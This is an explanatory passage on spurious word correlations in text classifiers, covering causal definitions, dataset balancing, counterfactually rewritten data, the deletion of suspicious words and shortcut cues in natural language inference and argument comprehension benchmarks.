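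Correlations like the one for "pizza" are also more likely to fail on data from other sources, because word frequencies change between sources more easily than meanings do. Reviewers in another dataset might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as a criticism.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem with two conditions. Some factor must be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and its link with the label must be able to change elsewhere. The paper's example resembles the pneumonia scans, but a hospital's standard opening text in medical notes replaces the metal token. This text doesn't help distinguish between two patients at that hospital, and it probably wouldn't help at a new one either.

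Under this definition, a word's weight can differ between domains without the word being spurious. Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may have a stronger negative weight in book reviews than in reviews of kitchen appliances. They don't consider it spurious in either, because it has a direct causal relationship with the label.

A token can also come from the label itself, for instance if a clerk decides which messages are complaints and then stamps them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests a training method on artificial tokens, some that depend on the label and some that share a hidden cause with it.

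Looking for reliance on a name doesn't require editing any texts. Suppose reviewers' opinions produce their words, and a classifier's output never changes with the director's name. Then, under certain assumptions, favourable reviews should have the same range of scores with and without the name, and so should unfavourable ones. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that the right comparison depends on the causal structure, such as whether the opinion produces the text or the text determines the label. But *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves that passing such a comparison doesn't show that the output would stay the same if the name changed.

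A linear classifier doesn't need this indirect check, because a word's weight already gives the change in score. Deciding whether the correct label would also change is harder, and the weight doesn't help with that.

### Words that are needed but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used the term "spurious" for two different problems. In the first, a word is irrelevant to the label, as a director's name is to the sentiment of a review. In the second, a word such as "not" doesn't determine the sentiment by itself, but readers often need it to work out the sentiment.

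They measure the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to documents that contain the word and have the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to documents that have neither the word nor the label. It is the chance that inserting the word would produce the label.

For "spielberg" and a favourable label, necessity and sufficiency are both low. For "not" and an unfavourable label, necessity is high but sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a favourable review only sometimes makes it unfavourable. Adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review would probably make it favourable, so that phrase has high sufficiency.

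Both probabilities are averages over many contexts. A film title is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but when the review's only judgment is that a film was "on a similar level as Titanic", the sentiment depends on the title.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. By this definition, "not" is spurious, and so are nearly all other words, because context can change the effect of almost any of them. They admit that the definition may be too strict. Necessity is more useful for deciding which features to delete.

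Removing "not" from the vocabulary lowers accuracy on the uneven set from 95% to 80%. With "not" included, a logistic regression on single words, without a penalty, gives it a weight of −2.80. The classifier labels 190 of the 200 sentences correctly and gets only the ten with "was not disappointing" wrong. Without "not", "was not delicious" looks the same as "was delicious", and the classifier labels only 160 sentences correctly.

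The weight of −2.80 is still a crude substitute for negation, because it lowers the score whatever the next word is. Adding word pairs as features gives "not delicious" and "not disappointing" their own weights, so the classifier can label all 200 sentences correctly. But if a stop list removes "not" before the program forms the pairs, both pairs disappear.

Joshi and colleagues found the same kind of harm in a neural network. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, and then removed information about a single feature from its internal representation. Accuracy hardly changed when the feature was a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, but when it was the number of words the two sentences shared, accuracy fell sharply on the examples that contradicted the usual association. The network needed this information even though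 shared words don't settle whether one sentence follows from another.

### Whether to balance the data

One remedy for a harmful correlation is to add, remove or reweight documents until it disappears, and there is evidence that this helps. Earlier research had found that models generalised better when trained on examples that were ambiguous for a model. Gardner and colleagues examined a training set from that research that kept only such examples, and found far fewer artifacts in it than in a random sample of the same size.

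Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and that smaller datasets take less compute to train on, but they object to balancing as a general solution. Balancing single words does not balance combinations of words. For example, a model trained on "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad" can get all four right by memorising the pairs, even though each word appears equally often with each label. A model that does this will misread "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

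Balancing the word pairs as well as the single words would make the task impossible, because "not delicious" would have to occur equally often with both labels, and no rule could then predict the label from the words. More generally, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest document is balanced, a model can't learn anything about the label from the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether some intermediate amount of balancing would be useful, or whether any method would find it.

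Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader told only that someone received one will reasonably assume that the person was happy. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but a program that had never learned it would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train programs on more negation, sarcasm and other contexts that override the usual meaning, and let them decline to answer when the text gives too little information. They gave a version of RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", and it labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, which they agree programs shouldn't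 rely on.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words across labels at once by reweighting the training examples, without changing the texts. For 3,866 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, this reduced the average gap between each word's label shares and an even split from 0.057 to 0.040. But in a sample of 200 word pairs, the average gap from the overall label shares rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Neural networks trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate when a word occurred with its usual label.

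Reweighting also doesn't add variety to the data. Balancing the uneven set would mean counting each of the ten sentences with "was not disappointing" five times. A network would still train on the same ten sentences, only with more weight on each, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the bias remained. However, on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences, the pretrained networks showed no strong evidence of bias after reweighting. All the texts in the study were short, so the results may not apply to long documents.

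For a linear classifier on single words, perfect balancing would reduce every word's weight to zero, as shown above. Balancing therefore makes sense only for selected words, such as names and header fields, that someone has already judged irrelevant. Experiments by Joshi and colleagues support this restriction. With balanced labels, their networks did about equally well with and without the planted exclamation marks, but networks trained on sentence pairs that shared most of their words still did poorly on pairs that shared few.

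### "Posting", "spielberg" and "not"

The z-test for artifacts flags all three words by a wide margin. At the rates that Ribeiro and colleagues found for "Posting", 1,000 posts divided equally between the atheism and Christian groups give a z of 14.5. If 80% of 1,000 reviews naming Spielberg are favourable, against a base rate of 50%, z is 19. If 56% of 10,000 reviews with "not" are unfavourable, z is 12. "Spielberg" has the highest z and "Posting" the second highest, so a high z does not show how objectionable a word is.

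The other definitions do separate the words:

| Test for a spurious word | "Posting" | "spielberg" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the label (Gardner and colleagues) | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| It correlates, but changing it wouldn't change the correct label (Eisenstein) | spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| It isn't sufficient for the label (Joshi and colleagues) | spurious and irrelevant | spurious and irrelevant | spurious but needed |
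| The correlation fails on new texts | spurious on web pages | depends on the next films | varies with how people use negation |
| A person wouldn't use it | spurious | disputed | not spurious |

The word "posting" is spurious by every test, so the analyst can remove the header lines without deciding which test is right. If accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts then drops, that is not a reason to restore them.

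Whether "spielberg" counts as a spurious feature depends on what the classifier is for. If a website only wants to sort this month's reviews, the name may improve accuracy slightly, and it could help classify a review that otherwise gives no opinion. If a studio wants to compare directors, the same weight is a serious fault, because Spielberg would get credit for praise that nobody wrote. Bell and Wang similarly criticise researchers for requiring correlations to generalise while rarely specifying to which data. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so the requirement means little without that detail.

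Whether a whole class of features counts as spurious can also depend on the classifier's purpose. In Verma's fake-news collection, the news agency's writing style was a shortcut, because the task was to recognise false articles. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) treats traces of how researchers processed the texts as spurious, but accepts differences in style as legitimate evidence. Style is relevant there because the task is to find out whether a machine wrote a text.

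A large weight on "not" is a reason to add word pairs as features and to test the classifier on negated sentences. Deleting the word would make the classifier worse, even though the table would look cleaner.

Even a word that is irrelevant to the label isn't always safe to delete. "Unsubscribe", from the complaints example, has no correlation with the label, so it passes the test that Gardner and colleagues use. Adding or removing it wouldn't turn a message into a complaint, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient by the measures of Joshi and colleagues. Yet without it, the classifier couldn't correct the count of "refund". The analyst should instead remove the whole footer from the messages before counting words, which removes both the noise and the word that cancelled it.

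## Finding the spurious words and removing them

Someone has to decide which suspicious words in a weight table to remove, but that person doesn't necessarily have to be an expert. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the job to online workers who knew the basics of religion but weren't machine learning specialists, and the workers did it well.

### Online workers who deleted words

The workers examined the newsgroup classifiers for atheism and Christianity. They saw only LIME's explanations of single posts, not a weight table for a whole classifier.

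LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on thousands of copies of a post with random words deleted. It uses an L1 penalty to select a few words, then finds the weights that minimise the sum of this quantity over all the copies:

closeness × (classifier's output − weighted sum of the selected words still present)²

Closeness is e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the copy's distance from the original post and σ is a constant that sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. Copies that keep most of the post's words therefore have the most influence. The weights describe how the classifier behaves near that one post, so the same word can get a different weight in another post. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per text. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words.

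Nobody can read an explanation for every post, so a program chose which explanations to show. It scored each word by taking the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It then picked posts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation had the highest total score for words not yet covered.

In one experiment, workers chose between the original classifier and the cleaned one. The cleaned classifier was better on web pages but worse on held-out posts. Workers compared explanations of six posts, and each explanation showed six words. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method, and the posts were chosen either by the program or at random. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four, and better when the program chose the posts.

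Another experiment started with the original classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per post, and marked the words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then marked words for each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round with five more people for each of the 50 produced 250.

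A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Along each path, the workers deleted about 200 words. Average accuracy on the web pages rose well above the original 57.3%, although the workers didn't know the classifiers would be tested on web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. When the posts were random, workers deleted 157 words on average and the classifiers improved less.

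Many of these leaks were fairly easy to judge. Most people can see that "posting" or a stranger's surname has nothing to do with belief in God, but "chicago" in a hotel review or "not" in a film review takes more thought. No group in the experiments worked from a single list of weights, so the results can't show whether a weight table would have helped the workers as much as the explanations of posts did.

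### People who saw the coefficients

Using a model's weights to catch its mistakes is harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear regression. The regression's coefficients work the same way as word weights, although the experiments didn't involve text. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the predictions. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area.

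The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers measured how far people's estimates differed from this inflated price.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing coefficients on correcting the price |
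|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | people corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | people corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated each price before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | people corrected it less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where this would have made their estimates more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the extra numbers overwhelmed them. This would explain why the warning helped. In the third experiment, people had to think about each apartment before they saw any coefficients, which may have had the same effect as the warning.

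The researchers had themselves used the coefficients to design the odd apartment. They could see that the model gave bathrooms a large weight regardless of the other features, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. An analyst with a weight table is in much the same position, since they are looking for faults in the model without also having to judge a particular case.

Working out a score by hand also gets harder as the model grows. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people tried this with models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations increased. Scoring a document with 200 different words can take 200 multiplications.

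Two studies showed people word weights, using the genuine and invented reviews of Chicago hotels. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest absolute weights in a linear support vector machine. Without help, people judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, and the highlights alone improved this only slightly. When people also saw the classifier's answer, the highlights made them more likely to accept it. They accepted it for 78.7% of reviews when the highlights marked the words with large weights, and for 73.4% when the highlights marked random words, which was still more often than without highlights. Some of the added trust therefore did not depend on the weights.

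In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in its prediction without changing the experience described. Some participants saw highlights based on the weights of a logistic regression during practice, but nobody saw highlights in the tests that followed. Those who had practised with highlights guessed the classifier's prediction correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for the others, which is no real difference. Their edits lowered the classifier's confidence by 8.9 percentage points on average, against 5.9 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so the benefit was small and uncertain.

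A short weight table worked much better, although it described a different model. Arora and colleagues also tested people on BERT, a neural language model that they had trained on the same task. They fitted a linear classifier to BERT's answers on 13,700 further reviews, then showed participants its top 20 words for each class and highlights based on its weights. In the tests, participants who had practised with both the table and the highlights lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points. The drop was 14.9 points for those who had practised with the highlights alone, 9.2 for those who had no explanations and 6.1 for those who had used LIME. Each group had only about 25 people, but the difference between the group with the table and the group without explanations was statistically significant.

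### Comparing each word with a substitute

Wang and Culotta tried to automate part of the judgement. They fitted a logistic regression to each of four datasets and kept the words with large positive or negative weights, which left 366 candidates for the film reviews. They then checked what happens to the label when a different word appears in a similar sentence.

For every sentence that contains a candidate word, the method finds the most similar sentence without that word. To compare sentences, it takes up to five words on each side of the candidate, leaves out the candidate, and uses BERT to turn this context into a list of numbers. It then finds the sentence whose context has the closest numbers.

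One favourable sentence contained "smoothly under the direction of spielberg". Its match, "it works under the direction of kevin", was also favourable despite the different name, which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious. By contrast, a favourable sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched an unfavourable one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", so "refreshing" looks genuine.

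With favourable sentences labelled +1 and unfavourable ones −1, the average over all the matches estimates the word's treatment effect:

effect = average of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

Suppose "refreshing" occurs in ten favourable sentences, and six of their matches are unfavourable. Each of those six pairs contributes 2 and each of the other four contributes 0, so the effect is 12/10 = 1.2. If only one of ten matches for "spielberg" is unfavourable, the effect is 0.2.

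This calculation works only if the matches closely resemble the original sentences. When half of all sentences are unfavourable, about half of any randomly chosen matches will be too, so a name that occurs only in favourable sentences would get an effect of about 1.0, even if it had nothing to do with anyone's opinion. This can easily happen because names often appear in contexts that no other sentence resembles. Wang and Culotta found that some genuine and spurious words had very similar effects but differed in how closely their matches resembled the original sentences.

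They therefore trained a second classifier, which sorts words instead of documents. Its inputs include the treatment effect, the effect among the five closest matches, several measures of how similar the matches are, and the word's original weight. Two annotators labelled the training words as spurious or genuine and agreed on about 96% of them. The review datasets had 200 to 300 labelled words each, and the datasets for recognising toxic (abusive) text had fewer.

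The table below gives the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine word. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
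| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An AUC of 0.657 means that the classifier ranks about one in three pairs of a spurious and a genuine word in the wrong order, so a person should check its output before deleting any words. Some of the errors came from genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. The classifier also can't be more reliable than the annotators' idea of what counts as genuine. For a few hundred words, labeling them all by hand might be just as easy. The method should save more work on a new dataset, since the last column suggests that labels from a related dataset often work almost as well as labels from the new one.

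The treatment effect could also mislead an analyst about suppressor variables. In the complaints example, the estimated effect of "unsubscribe" would probably be close to zero, even though the classifier needs the word.

### The trade-off between the majority and minority groups

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the document classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested the resulting classifiers separately on the majority group, such as favourable reviews that mention Spielberg, and the minority group, such as unfavourable reviews that mention him.

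In the minority group, the AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. In the majority group, it fell by about 20 points in both datasets. The majority group was larger, so the combined result gradually got worse as more words were removed. For toxicity, accuracy in the minority group rose by up to 20 points on Wikipedia comments and 30 on tweets. These groups included only sentences chosen for containing the top words, so the changes on an ordinary test set could be much smaller.

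Whether removal improves overall accuracy depends on the size of the two groups where people will use the classifier. Suppose it costs 20 points of accuracy in the majority group and gains 30 in the minority group. If 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, accuracy on those reviews changes by

0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 30 = −10 points

If his next film is bad and only 30% of the reviews are favourable, the change is

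0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 30 = +15 points

With these numbers, the gains and losses from removing the name cancel out when the minority group makes up 40% of the reviews. A developer who looks only at the original test set would see the 10-point loss and might put the name back.

Average accuracy also isn't always what matters most. Terms for ethnic groups can predict toxicity because those groups are often targets of harassment. Harmless comments that contain these terms are then in the minority group in the data, and a classifier that relies on the terms will flag too many of these comments. A website could reasonably accept lower average accuracy to avoid this.

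Wang and Culotta also tried keeping only words from a combined general list of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative opinion words, which is simpler than judging each candidate. The results were about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than with their own method. The list lacked words that are evidence only in a particular setting, such as "typo" in a book review. It also couldn't distinguish praise for a comedian's "joke" from the complaint that a film "is a joke".

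### Rewriting reviews so that the label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) changed the training data instead of deleting words. They hired people to rewrite IMDB film reviews from favourable to unfavourable, or the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. These workers replaced adjectives, added sarcasm, or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

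This kind of edit is called a counterfactual edit. Adding the rewritten reviews to the originals weakens the association between the label and any word the editors leave alone. Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 original reviews, 70 of them unfavourable. The editors change the opinions but not the genre, so 70 of the 100 rewritten reviews are favourable. A logistic regression using only this word would give it a weight of −0.85 on the original reviews and +0.85 on the rewritten ones. In the combined set, "horror" occurs in 100 reviews with each label and gets a weight of zero. "Great" and "worst" keep their weights because editors tend to add or remove them.

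When Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on only the original or only the rewritten reviews, its top words included "romantic", "my", "lives", "horror", "jesus" and "script". When they trained it on both sets together, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

The researchers' claim that editors never changed such words can't be true of their whole list, which includes "even". Editors removed "even" more often than most words when they made an unfavourable review favourable, so it may be a mild sign of complaint, as in "it isn't even funny", rather than an accident of the data.

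The accuracy of the support vector machine shows how much it had depended on words that the editors left in place:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% |
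| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 87.8% | 76.2% |

Training on more original reviews hardly improved the classifier's accuracy on the rewritten ones. Even with 19,000 original reviews, accuracy was only 60.9%. The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Using rewritten reviews for half of the set lowered accuracy on the original test reviews by 1.4 points and raised it on the rewritten ones by 33.

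Part of that gain comes from testing on reviews edited in the same way as the training reviews, so results on other texts are more informative. Replacing half of the 3,400 training reviews with rewritten ones raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.1% on Amazon reviews, from 61.2% to 66.5% on tweets and from 81.8% to 87.6% on Yelp reviews. These gains are smaller, but they show that some of what the classifier learned carried over to other sources.

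### When rewritten data fail to help

The cancellation that removes "horror" also removes any other word that the editors leave in place, including genuine evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a pair of sentences in the style of SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which then contradicts the first. A naive Bayes classifier trained on only the original and edited pairs would give every other word a weight of zero, including "two", although changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

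Joshi and He worked out when this harm outweighs the benefit in a simple linear model. Its features are either genuine, with a fixed relationship to the label, or spurious, with a relationship that disappears in the test data. All have the same amount of noise, and the genuine features together are as informative as the spurious ones. If editors change every genuine feature, training on the edited data gives the spurious ones zero weight. If they change only some, the model can't distinguish the other genuine features from the spurious ones. If the edited features then carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by the squared distance between the class averages, the model does worse than one trained without edits.

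Joshi and He's experiments with RoBERTa supported this. They trained it on 1,400 SNLI examples. Half were edits in which people had only inserted words. The model was 79% accurate on new edits of that kind but 55% accurate on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples was 69% accurate on the negation edits. Including more kinds of edits without increasing the number of examples improved accuracy on MNLI, a similar task with sentences from other sources.

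The amount of data matters too. On MNLI, Joshi and He found that edited data helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman found that 8,300 examples of edited data had no advantage over the same number of ordinary ones (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020). One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The edited set had about 42,500 different sequences of four words, while the ordinary sets had about 60,200.

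Editors can also introduce spurious features. In SNLI, words such as "not" and "no" were already associated with contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edited data strengthened this association. On test examples that contained a negation but no contradiction, RoBERTa's accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data made RoBERTa worse on sentences with an irrelevant negation. An instruction to change as little as possible encourages editors to add "not", much as the instructions for the fake hotel reviews encouraged people to name the city.

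Later work has tried to make the rewrites more varied or to change how models learn from them. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews with larger changes than a human editor would make. In some settings, these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than manual edits did. *PairCFR* (2024) notes that edited data don't always help on texts from other sources, and adds a training objective that uses each original together with its edited version.

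Most of the failures involved neural networks judging pairs of sentences. Film reviews may suit the method better because they usually express an opinion in several places, and editors have to change enough of these to reverse the overall verdict. The edits were also fairly varied. When two people rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

### Words that take over the deleted weight

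Deleting a word from the vocabulary removes its weight, but leaves the pattern that produced the weight in the data. When the classifier trains again, other words that carry the same cue can take over. For a least-squares classifier with two words and no penalty, the change is easy to calculate. If each word occurs at most once per document, deleting the first changes the weight of the second by

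weight of the first × (share of documents with the second word that contain the first − share of documents without the second word that contain the first)

Suppose "spielberg" has a weight of +0.4 in such a classifier, and occurs in 60% of the reviews that contain "steven" and in 0.1% of the rest. Deleting "spielberg" raises the weight of "steven" by 0.4 × 0.599, or about 0.24. That is more than half of the deleted weight, and it now also raises the scores of reviews that mention Steven Soderbergh. Before the deletion, the spurious weight affected only reviews that mentioned Spielberg.

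The analyst therefore has to refit the classifier after each deletion and read the new table. The workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study did something similar over three rounds, because each new group saw explanations of a retrained classifier. Repeated deletion and refitting is useful when a cue depends on a small number of words, such as the parts of a header or the names of a few frequent writers.

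Often the cue is spread across many words. Kaushik and colleagues took the original training reviews and deleted every passage that an editor had changed, which should have removed most of the opinions. A support vector machine trained on the remaining text still classified 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, and naive Bayes classified 59.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. This can happen without any single word having a large weight, so someone reading the top of the table might find nothing else to delete.

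In Verma's fake-news collection, a classifier still did well without its 1,000 highest-weighted words, because almost any habit of the news agency's writers could reveal the label. Deleting more words would eventually remove the evidence needed to detect false news. Adding genuine articles from other publishers would weaken the link between the agency's style and the label.

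## Shortcuts in neural text classifiers and language models

A neural network has no single number for each word to sort and read, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Researchers who suspected a Clever Hans effect in a network therefore tested it much as Pfungst tested the horse, by hiding a part of the text that should have been necessary to answer correctly, or by changing the examples so that the suspected cue no longer pointed to the right answer.

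### Judging two sentences from one of them

Much of this work used natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI and MNLI datasets. A program takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MNLI used the same kind of writing task, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

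In natural language inference, the label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis shouldn't do much better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. A logistic regression on words and short strings of characters gave similar results, so a table of its weights could have exposed much of the problem.

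The cues came from the workers' habits. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, or that the person in it is asleep. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted how often particular words in SNLI hypotheses went with each label. These were among the strongest signs of a contradiction:

| Word in the hypothesis | Hypotheses with the word | Share that are contradictions |
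|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 108 | 88% |
| "Nobody" | 52 | 100% |
| "alone" | 50 | 90% |
| "cat" | 49 | 84% |
| "asleep" | 43 | 91% |

"Cat" is probably there because so many of the captions describe dogs. Implied hypotheses tended to contain general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones added details that the caption didn't mention, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". The workers' instructions may have led them to some of these words, much as the assignment to invent hotel reviews led writers to use "chicago". The SNLI guidelines gave the example of a caption about two dogs running through a field, with the implied hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most associated with implication.

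Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, by the widest margin on SNLI, where its accuracy was 69.0%. On the other four it did no better than always guessing that label. In three of those four, people had only judged existing pairs and had not written hypotheses for the dataset.

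A good score from the hypothesis alone isn't always a sign of bad data. In one dataset, many hypotheses stated that something was sentient. The network correctly accepted this for "Experts" and "Mr. Falls" and rejected it for "The campaign", which requires knowledge of the world but no inference from the premise. In another dataset, the cue was bad grammar. Its builders had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and unsuitable replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had labelled correctly. Of the 50 that were implied by the premise, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that were not. Few frequent words in this dataset gave away the label, so a list of suspicious words would have shown little sign of the problem.

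These experiments measure the datasets but don't show what a network does when it can read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three neural models that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that the models relied heavily on the cues. That is plausible, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. A model that only followed fastText's cues would have got every hard example wrong, so these networks must also have used the premise.

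Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that the pair is not a contradiction. Researchers still train models on hypotheses alone, now partly to reduce the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, to help correct the training of a model that reads both sentences.

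### Choosing the option with "not"

In 2019, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Each example gives a claim and a reason, and the program has to pick which of two statements links the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

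In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) report that BERT reached 77.0% accuracy on an argument comprehension task in the best of 20 training runs, three points below the average for untrained people. They doubted the result because the task requires knowledge of subjects like search engines and monopolies, which nobody had given the model, and there were only 1,210 training examples.

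Niven and Kao first hid the claim and the reason, so that BERT saw only the two options. Its best run reached 71.2% accuracy. Adding back only the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to 71 and conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. This is weak evidence because it compares only the best runs. Adding back either the reason or the claim alone lowered BERT's median accuracy.

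The most useful single cue was "not". When only one option contained it, that option was right 61% of the time, and this rule applied to 64% of the examples. Using the rule where it applied and guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. In the test set the rule was right only 52% of the time, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do", and in word pairs such as "will not". BERT also depended on "not" less than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were more reliable.

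Niven and Kao got much clearer evidence from a balanced test, in which they added a copy of every example with the opposite claim and the opposite answer. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every option is then right once and wrong once, so no rule that uses only the options can beat 50%. BERT's best run scored 53.3%, and the median was 50.5%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This conclusion fits BERT after training on this small dataset, but it doesn't extend to later language models.

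### Taking shared words for implication

A weight table would have rows for "nobody" and "not", but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a cue that involves no particular word. They suspected that networks trained on MNLI treat a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words also occur in the premise. The training data mostly fit this rule, which gives the right label for 2,158 MNLI training pairs and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could learn a second shortcut for them and keep the first.

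The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, a test set called HANS. The rule gives the right answer for half of them. It fails, for example, on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it. Some pairs test narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it.

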